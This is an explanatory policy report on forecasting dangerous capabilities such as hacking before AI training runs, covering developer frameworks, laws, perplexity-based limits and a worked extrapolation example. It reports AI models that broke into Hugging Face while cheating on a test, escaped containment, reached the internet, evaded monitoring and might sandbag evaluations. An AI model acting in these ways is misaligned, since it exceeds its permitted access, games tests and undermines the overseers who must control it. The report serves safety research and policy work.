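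Epoch AI's later article *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues more directly that dangerous hacking skills were foreseeable. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased OpenAI model were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, using at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. By then, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could already consistently take over AISI's simulated company network, and GPT-5.6 Sol had found new vulnerabilities in widely used software during Irregular's tests.

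This is good evidence that tests of a finished model can reveal what it might do in the real world. It is much weaker evidence about forecasts made before training, because testers got most of these results from the same models or closely related ones. The article also describes the Mythos models and GPT-5.6 Sol as very large leaps above the earlier trend. A developer planning a run in late 2025 could have predicted from that trend that hacking skill would keep growing, but would have expected a model like Mythos Preview about seven months later than it arrived.

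## Do company rules or laws require a forecast before a run begins?

Few company rules or laws require a forecast before a run begins, though even a forecast that is wrong by several months could lead a developer to prepare safeguards earlier. Most call for an assessment once a model exists, usually before the company releases it or uses it heavily in-house. A few provisions do involve predictions. Anthropic can meet one of its thresholds based on an expectation, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice must estimate when their models will reach a new level of risk. None of these rules appears to require an estimate of how training on a particular target domain would change a hazardous skill.

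### OpenAI

OpenAI's first safety framework, a beta version from December 2023, included forecasting among its purposes, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. The beta called for tests "before, during, and after training", including whenever effective compute (computation adjusted for better training methods) more than doubled.

The later rules depend on what a model can already do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The stricter rule therefore applies only once a checkpoint reaches the Critical threshold, so planning a training run doesn't trigger it.

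In practice, OpenAI has acted on weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cited the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level. The company paused its largest planned frontier RL run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). This is a rare public example of a developer holding back a post-training run because of hazardous skills, but the evidence concerned existing models, not what the paused run would teach.

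OpenAI also began rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the company's computing costs.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour, so they focus more on controlling a run than on predicting what the model will learn. The word "continuing" also leaves open how much a developer must show before a run starts.

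OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's precautions into three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. When staff start using a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. When the public gets access, OpenAI adds protections against misuse. Isolation can limit the harm from a skill nobody predicted, so a forecast is less critical during research.

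OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, says risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", but the main tests come before deployment. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out, but this is a cautious reading of test results rather than a prediction about a future run.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

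Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to set fairly mechanical triggers for a full assessment. Version 2.2, from May 2025, called for one when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, judged by tests in risky domains, or when six months of post-training improvements had accumulated. It also called for staff to make "informal forecasts" about whether further training would raise the results before the next round of testing. Those forecasts could cover a hazardous side effect, but the policy didn't require a separate one for each target domain.

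Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the company's commitments to pause unilaterally. It relies more on risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months.

A forecast can trigger the policy's threshold for AI research, which applies if Anthropic observes or expects a large enough speed-up in AI progress caused by AI. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met this threshold. It said this was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

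Anthropic therefore didn't have to wait for a finished model to pass a test. A similar rule for hacking might require stronger safeguards whenever a developer expects a planned run to produce a model that can break into well-defended networks. If the forecast was too high, the developer would add safeguards earlier than necessary, and if it was too low, the model could become dangerous before they were ready.

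The case is also a limited precedent. Anthropic forecast a general rate of progress, which METR was measuring at about the same time. The effect of one training domain on one hazardous skill is much harder to estimate. Anthropic also made the judgement itself, and outsiders can't fully check it.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability thresholds called critical capability levels. The company tests its models at intervals and before release. For AI research skills, it also assesses large-scale internal use. Its "early warning evaluations" have an "alert threshold" below the critical level, so that staff can respond before a model reaches it.

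Setting the alert threshold requires a forecast, because the gap has to be larger than the improvement expected before the next test. Suppose, hypothetically, that the critical level is a score of 50% on a hacking test, scores rise by 4 points a month, and the company tests every three months. The alert should be at

50 − (4 × 3) = 38%

or lower. A model that scores 37% would then stay below 50% until the next test. But if a new coding run doubled the pace to 8 points a month, the model would cross the critical level in less than two months. The framework doesn't single out training domains as a reason to adjust the alert, although a developer could do so.

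### Laws and codes

The EU's AI Act sets obligations for the most capable general-purpose models, and its voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The main American laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which apply to large frontier developers.

| Law or code | Start date | What triggers an assessment |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025 | Stages that the developer chooses in advance, such as an amount of training computation; a full assessment before release |
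| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Release of a new or substantially changed model; extensive internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Largely the same events as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar rules, with an annual independent audit from 2028 |

The Code comes closest to requiring a forecast. A company that signs it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. But a company could make this estimate by extending a trend, without considering whether the next run will be on coding or office work.

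The AI Act also has a rule that can apply before training ends. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed a set amount of training computation. The notification is based on how much computation the developer plans to use and does not include a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

The EU rules on post-training mostly apply after a model has changed. A company must revise its safety report if post-training changes a model's capabilities, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. At least every six months, it must also consider whether the reports for its most capable models need updating.

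California's law can cover a developer as soon as it starts training, because it includes companies that have begun a run and intend to use enough computation. The law also counts computation used for later fine-tuning and RL. But the assessments it requires depend on release and internal use. Developers set and publish their own capability thresholds, so a company could require a pre-run forecast in its framework and would then have to follow that framework.

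The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An annual audit might reveal that a company skipped an assessment it had promised, but it is less likely to catch a dangerous side effect in time, since a developer can start and finish a post-training run between audits.

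### Amodei's plan for new legislation

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

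The waiting period applies to a model that already exists, so a developer can test it first. But blocking a run before it starts would require a forecast of what the run will produce, or at least a rule based on something known in advance, such as the amount of computation planned.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". But the company has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

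The plan was poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

### Limits based on predicting text

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on the day Amodei's plan appeared. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the exact limit and the way to pass the check are still undecided.

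Their suggested yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a base model predicts text. For a passage of T tokens,

loss = −(log p1 + log p2 + … + log pT) / T

perplexity = e^loss

where p1 is the probability that the model gave to the first token that actually appeared, p2 is the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Better predictions give a lower loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

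OpenAI measures this loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be." Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, similarly objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. So even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, a developer would not know whether the model will be able to write exploits.

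**The measure could miss gains from RL.** Pretraining loss describes the base model before RL. If a developer trains one copy of a base model on coding and another on office work, both have the same pretraining loss, however different their hacking skills become. The side effect of choosing coding, S(d, C) − S(a, C), could therefore be large while the measure shows no difference. Measuring the loss again after RL might not help either. RL rewards successful attempts at tasks, not accurate predictions of ordinary text, so a model could get better at hacking while its predictions stay the same or get worse.

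Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after its initial training, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it misses gains from RL. Kaplan's figures, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compare loss with Anthropic's internal index of general capability:

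| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below both o1 and o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. Some of the gap may also come from o3's longer reasoning before it answers.

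The same pattern appears over a longer period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. Loss has fallen quickly again since GPT-5.3, so it now tracks more of the company's progress.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on base-model perplexity. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models, Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts general capability from the base model's perplexity and the finished model's release date. Capability rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. A limit on perplexity would therefore at most roughly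 halve the pace of improvement, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75% of the original pace. The estimate doesn't separate RL from other improvements, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to closed models.

The second drawback Kaplan names is that a company can move the number by changing how it trains a model or formats the test. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity because it gives any passage containing a Z a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable.

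Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same probability to a passage, with a total loss of 240. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 320, their losses per token are 0.96 and 0.75, although the second predicts the passage no better. David Manheim objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that a simple limit would be unfair to Anthropic for this reason. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for the difference is easy and that they were not making a specific proposal.

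Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more RL, which "may be a more dangerous path". Hazardous side-effect capabilities could then improve during RL, which the measure doesn't cover. Pachocki's proposal could address this, because it would base limits on "perplexity and other measurements".

Kaplan would use several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The Rupture Brief criticises Altman and Brockman's essay for naming no outside verifier, whereas Kaplan's reply includes evaluators inside companies.

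Supporters see the measure as a useful start. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric for setting limits, and another METR employee preferred it to computation alone, because much recent progress comes from using computation more efficiently. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, disagrees with restricting models for being too capable, partly because companies would keep improving their methods while they waited. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computation or delays before deployment, neither of which requires a forecast of what a model can do.

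### Using insider forecasts as a trigger

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that forecasts trigger regulation. Abaluck argues that rules based on demonstrated capabilities may take effect too late, after a model has acquired a dangerous skill that nobody measured. A government agency or its contractor would build several AI forecasters with read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would run in secure environments to keep each company's secrets from its competitors.

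Each forecaster would estimate the probability of specified disasters over 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company's current or planned work went ahead. Companies would need authorisation for training runs and deployments whose forecast risk exceeded a set level. If the risk got too high, the regulator could pause development until the forecast risk of resuming fell and stayed low.

The forecasts would have to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market. Abaluck's example specifies the model, its deployment date, and which safeguards are missing. It defines the outcome as a biological incident that kills at least one million people by a set deadline, with the model playing a substantial role in causing it. A similar forecast for side effects could give the chance that the model from a planned coding run takes over a particular simulated network. The developer would need a second forecast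 for an office-work run of the same size to see how much the choice of domain matters.

Disasters are too rare for anyone to test whether such forecasts are accurate. Abaluck therefore proposes also having the models predict more common events, such as unreleased models' benchmark scores, and comparing their accuracy with that of proven human forecasters before relying on them. The best AI forecasters now do about as well as the median member of the public, but worse than the best human forecasters. Access to inside information might narrow that gap.

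Abaluck acknowledges that the forecasters might collude with the models they monitor, that companies or models might hide information from them, and that the forecasts would show that some action is needed but not which action would work. The proposal also does not settle how much risk should trigger a pause. Abaluck considers a 10% chance of human extinction within a year clearly unacceptable, but leaves lower thresholds to later work.

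## How would an assessment before a run work, and what would it miss?

No developer appears to have published an estimate, made before a coding run, of how the run would change its model's hacking skill. The procedure below for making one is pieced together from research on trial runs, proxy tasks and trends, and is not an established practice.

OpenAI came closest to such an assessment when it did smaller-scale training and testing while its largest planned RL run was on hold in August 2026. It wanted to study how its models behaved, check its safeguards and gather evidence that the models were aligned, meaning that they acted as their developers intended. It did not mention estimating which skills the full run would improve.

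### Seven steps for a planned coding run

1. Write down the plan and the hazards. The plan covers the base model, training data, algorithm and amount of computation. Each hazard needs a test, a number of attempts and a capability threshold.
2. Test the base model at full effort, with good agent software, a generous token limit and its safeguards off.
3. Train small copies of the model on different material, using the same method and amount of computation for each.
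4. Extrapolate each copy's results to the size of the full run.
5. Estimate the probability that the full run will cross each threshold, allowing for errors in the extrapolation.
6. Decide whether to start the run, change its data or strengthen safeguards first, following a rule written before the trial results came in.
7. Test again at checkpoints chosen in advance, and revise the forecast.

Safety engineers in other industries also begin their work at the start of development, according to Long's *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026). They first draw a boundary around the parts of the system they are responsible for. For a coding run, the boundary should include the training environments and the surrounding network, because an agent can do harm while it trains. Long notes that engineers usually focus on harm from intended use, whereas AI developers must also list hazards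 from deliberate misuse.

Testing at full effort matters because every later step builds on the base model's score. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model might recognise a test of dangerous skills and deliberately do badly. Fine-tuning the model on the skill may reveal what it can really do, but only if the developer has examples to train on, and there are none for kinds of attack that nobody has discovered.

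Developers already do some checks before training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the company checked the training environments for Claude Mythos Preview for ways to earn rewards without doing the task, and for tasks that might encourage a model to seek power. It found and fixed many problems but missed others, which it found only when the model behaved badly in training. These checks concern the model's dispositions rather than its skills. Before running the trials, a developer would need to label the security-related tasks in a coding dataset, and a similar review could do that.

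The trials need at least three comparison arms, which are copies of the model that differ only in their training material:

| Training material | What the developer learns |
|---|---|
| The planned coding tasks | How much hacking improves under the actual plan |
| Coding tasks with the security-related ones replaced by other coding | How much of the improvement comes from the security tasks |
| An unrelated domain, such as office work | How much hacking would improve anyway |

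If removing the security tasks eliminates most of the improvement in hacking, the developer can leave them out of the full run. If training on office work improves hacking just as much, changing the domain won't help. The developer could also train a fourth copy directly on hacking to get a rough upper limit on the model's ability, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has finished its coding trial, and the trained copy solves 30% of the problems on a hacking test. The developer's threshold is 60%, and the full run will use 20 times as much computation as the trial. These numbers are invented.

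To extrapolate in a straight line without passing 100%, the developer converts each success rate p into log-odds, which have no upper limit:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Zero corresponds to a success rate of 50%. By testing several checkpoints of the trial, the developer finds that the log-odds rise by 0.15 each time the computation doubles, with a standard error of 0.08. The central forecast follows in a few steps:

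- The score after the trial is ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.847.
- The threshold is ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405.
- A twentyfold increase in computation is log2(20) = 4.322 doublings.
- The expected gain is 4.322 × 0.15 = 0.648.
- The forecast is −0.847 + 0.648 = −0.199, which converts back to a success rate of 45%.

The threshold is therefore 0.405 + 0.199 = 0.604 above the central forecast. The uncertainty in the trial grows with the number of doublings, so the standard error for the full run is 4.322 × 0.08 = 0.346. To reach the threshold, the model would have to beat the forecast by 0.604 / 0.346 ≈ 1.75 standard errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of this is about 4%.

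That figure assumes that the gain per doubling will stay the same for the whole run. It might shrink as the model approaches a ceiling, or grow as the model becomes reliable enough to complete long attacks. Suppose the developer allows for this with an additional error of 0.6 in log-odds. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.346² + 0.6²) = 0.693

The central forecast is still 45%, but the threshold is now only 0.87 standard errors (0.604/0.693) above it, so the chance of crossing the threshold is about 19%.

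The developer can measure the 0.08 by repeating the trial, but cannot learn from this what happens at 20 times the computation. To measure the additional error, the developer would need a record of similar forecasts and the results of the full runs that followed. No such public record exists for hazardous side effects, so 0.6 is a judgement. With an error of that size, the full run could easily end at 31% or 60% instead of 45%, even if the trial measured the gain perfectly.

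Published results give only a loose idea of whether 0.6 is reasonable. The two ceilings that Cheng, Huang and colleagues estimated for coding in their mixed run differ by 0.43 in log-odds. A developer's own past runs would be a better guide, but less useful if the new model is very different from earlier ones. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview's alignment, it gave its experience with earlier models less weight than before because the jump in capabilities from Opus 4.6 was unusually large.

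The choice of this one number has a large effect on the result:

| Additional extrapolation error | Chance of crossing 60% |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 0.3 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 19% |
| 1.0 | 28% |

If the developer's rule is to strengthen its safeguards whenever the chance exceeds 10%, any additional error above about 0.32 triggers the rule. The developer should therefore decide how much additional error to assume before it sees the trial results. Otherwise, someone who wants the run to start could choose a number that keeps the chance below 10%.

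Now suppose that the other two copies also score 30% after their trials, but improve more slowly. The standard errors are the same for each:

| Training material | Gain per doubling | Central forecast | Chance of crossing 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned coding tasks | 0.15 | 45% | 19% |
| Coding without security tasks | 0.12 | 42% | 14% |
| Office work | 0.10 | 40% | 12% |

The estimated chance of crossing the threshold is 19% for coding and 12% for office work, but the trials are weak evidence that office work is safer. Coding improves hacking by an estimated 0.05 more per doubling than office work does, with a standard error of 0.08 × √2, or about 0.11. Even if both extrapolations have the same errors and these cancel, the probability that coding improves hacking more is only about 67%. The chance of crossing exceeds the 10% limit for all three runs, so the developer has better grounds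 for strengthening its safeguards than for changing the domain.

The developer can then test the forecast at checkpoints, while there is still time to act on it. When the coding run has used a quarter of its computation, five times as much as the trial, the expected score is 38%. If the model scores 45%, it has gained about 0.28 per doubling of computation instead of 0.15. Two more doublings at that rate would take it to 59%, so the chance of crossing the threshold is now close to even. Because the gains come with each doubling, the developer should space the checks by computation rather than by date.

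### Before the run, during it or before release

Each moment for checking has its own weakness:

| | Before the run | During the run | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer can test | The base model and small trial copies | A checkpoint of the actual model | The finished model |
| What it can still change | The data, the size of the run, the isolation and whether to start | Whether to continue, and under what safeguards | Who gets access, and under what safeguards |
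| Main weakness | The result depends on extrapolation | The skill may appear between checks, and the model may already cause harm | The check is too late for harm during training or internal use |

Most published rules focus on release. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares this to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Thieves could also steal a company's research advances before it builds a dangerous model, which a check before release would not prevent.

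Several incidents in 2026 showed that models can cause trouble while they are still in training. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was testing on an information-search task found a way to send queries to a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI had announced stronger isolation and monitoring only a month earlier, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. After the September incident, it paused the training of its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months.

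OpenAI's monitoring caught the incident, but its automatic shutdown failed. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI later resumed RL training with tighter security and no internet access. In November, OpenAI wrote that a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

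*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI's RL runs had no such monitoring when testing began on 21 July, and that agents could have avoided monitoring in several ways. The two researchers, one from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, tested the company's systems for three weeks, with access to its internal code and about a dozen of its staff.

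OpenAI had given a somewhat different account in August, writing that its earlier monitoring focused on internal use and frontier RL runs but did not cover every training run in which models used tools. Under either account, a model could have developed a dangerous skill during some runs without its use of that skill being monitored. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all RL training and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

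Models in training can also be less safe than the ones customers use, because they may not have finished their safety training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack its new containment, the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between supposedly isolated tasks.

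A developer that expects a run to make a model much better at hacking can strengthen the isolation before the run begins and check that the shutdown works. A forecast of hacking skill would not by itself have closed the gap that the agent found on 20 September.

### Why tests understate danger and report it late

Tests at checkpoints also detect dangers with a delay, even if the developer runs them constantly. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically. It places all dangers on a single scale of severity and assumes that a system never tests positive for a danger above its true level. The testers' estimate is the most severe danger that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high.

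The quality of the tests at each level of danger u is a sensitivity r(u). If the system's true level is y, the chance that the tests show it to be at or above a threshold y* is

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

When a system has only just crossed the threshold, y is almost equal to y*, so the integral and the chance of detection are both close to zero. The chance of detection rises as the system moves further past the threshold, and it rises faster if the tests in that range are more sensitive.

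Take a hypothetical scale from 0 to 100 with a threshold of 60. If the sensitivity is 0.2 per point everywhere, the formula becomes 1 − e^(−0.2 × (y − 60)):

| True level of danger | Chance that tests show at least 60 |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0% |
| 62 | 33% |
| 65 | 63% |
| 70 | 86% |

On average, these tests understate the true level by about 5 points, which is 1 divided by the sensitivity. Bova and colleagues call this shortfall the estimator's bias. They use "lag" to mean how far a system moves past a threshold before anyone notices. If danger rises by 4 points a month, the developer's chance of detecting the crossing doesn't reach 86% until two and a half months after it happens.

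A gap in the tests makes the lag worse. Suppose the developer has no useful test for levels between 60 and 70. It then cannot detect the crossing until the system passes 70, however often it repeats its existing tests. The researchers recommend limiting such gaps by dividing effort between tests near the estimated frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

The assumption that estimates are never too high is not quite right, because real tests can also overstate a skill, for example when a model has seen the answers in training. But understating a skill is a particular problem for a pre-run assessment because it lowers the forecast's starting point. In the coding example, suppose the developer measures 30% after the trial but the model could solve 35% with better agent software. The central forecast should then be 51% instead of 45%, and the chance of crossing the threshold should be 29%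 instead of 19%.

### Is such an assessment feasible?

A developer can only test for hazards it has thought of. For example, Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might identify biological threats that people miss. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a real case that involved behaviour rather than skill. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on those failures.

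Isolation and monitoring are needed alongside the forecast because they offer some protection against hazards that nobody listed. But the September incident showed that they can fail too, and they don't help after release, when people may discover a skill that the developer never tested. A forecast that covers only hacking should not be presented as evidence that the run is safe in general.

Warning signs may also appear too late, even for hazards the developer tests for. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can happen. The model may gain both the warning skill and the dangerous one between two checks, or one underlying improvement may produce both at once. More frequent checks help in the first case but not the second. The comparison arms have the same weakness, because a small trial may stop before the underlying improvement occurs.

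Frontier runs also mix many domains, so there may be no separate "coding run" to assess. A developer could train one copy on the full planned mixture and another on the same mixture with the coding tasks replaced. Comparing the two would show what coding adds when the other domains are present. Adding up the effects of separate single-domain trials would be less reliable because domains can interact, as mathematics and code did in Cheng, Huang and colleagues' experiments.

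A developer may also change its plans, for example by adding environments, extending a run that is going well or replacing an unstable training method. After the September incident, OpenAI said that it would abandon training the model involved and start a new run with further alignment improvements. A forecast for the original run would not necessarily have applied to the new one. To allow for such changes, the developer can state what would make the assessment invalid, such as 50% more computation than planned or a new batch of security tasks. Changes within those limits need no new trial, though where to set the limits is a matter of judgement.

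The compute needed for trials is a serious obstacle. In the worked example, each trial uses 5% of the full run's compute, so three arms with three repetitions each would use 45%, not counting the tests. Trials one-hundredth the size of the full run would cut this to 9%, but the developer would then have to extrapolate across 6.6 doublings instead of 4.3.

A company can avoid some of this expense by starting with cheaper tests. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for developers whose models are behind the frontier, begins with preliminary, low-cost tests and sets thresholds below the hazardous level. A developer whose model is far below those thresholds could reasonably skip the trials. Companies at the frontier already devote considerable resources to safety, such as the computation OpenAI uses for monitoring. A full set of repeated trials before every run would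 still be a lot to ask of them, so they might run the trials only before their largest runs.

Commercial pressure could distort even a well-designed assessment. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Safety reviews will therefore rest on debatable judgements, and companies under pressure to continue may get approval for dangerous work. This pressure could affect judgements about the extrapolation error of 0.6, for example. In the mathematical model of testing, competition discourages companies from investing in good tests and can prevent them from acting on good results.

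Companies have sometimes accepted delays anyway. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing RL training to improve safety. These delays followed incidents, and a delay after an incident is easier to justify to investors than one based on a 19% forecast. The policy expert Andrew Freedman said that how long OpenAI's effort lasts would depend partly on market pressure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

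To limit convenient judgements, a developer could give an independent reviewer its forecast, assumed errors and decision rule before the run, then compare them with the results. An early forecast could still be inaccurate. Cotra considers it hard to put confident limits on the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead. But after several runs, the reviewer could tell whether events the developer gave a 20% chance happened about 20% of the time.

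Even accurate forecasts will produce many false alarms. If a developer strengthens its safeguards whenever the chance of crossing the threshold is 19%, the model will stay below it about four times out of five. At that chance, precautions that fully prevent the harm are still worthwhile if the harm would cost more than about five times as much as the precautions. At a 4% chance, it would have to cost 25 times as much. The damage from a model that can break into well-defended networks could easily exceed either multiple, so the expense of false alarms is less concerning than the risk that staff may stop taking them seriously.

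OpenAI handles the same problem in its monitoring by expecting the responsible teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A developer assessing a model before a run could likewise use the stronger safeguards unless the trials give good evidence that the model will stay below the threshold.

A simpler alternative is to assume that any large coding run on a frontier model will increase cyber risk. OpenAI took a similar approach in December 2025, when it began planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). The assumption takes almost no work and doesn't depend on uncertain extrapolation. It also fits the trend of frontier models getting better at hacking.

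The case for skipping the trials is strongest when the developer would use strong isolation and monitoring whatever the results. There is little reason to run trials that could not change any decision. In the worked example, all three arms led to the same decision about safeguards.

The assumption that coding training increases cyber risk is too crude for other decisions. It doesn't show whether the current safeguards will be enough, when the model might cross a threshold or whether removing the security tasks would help. It will also sometimes be wrong about the direction, since further coding training left GPT-5.2-Codex's hacking score flat. There is too little evidence about how coding training affects biology and chemistry capabilities to justify the same assumption for them. A developer could therefore assume that cyber risk will increase when it chooses its isolation and monitoring,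 and use comparison trials only where the result might change the training data, the size of the run or the decision to start.
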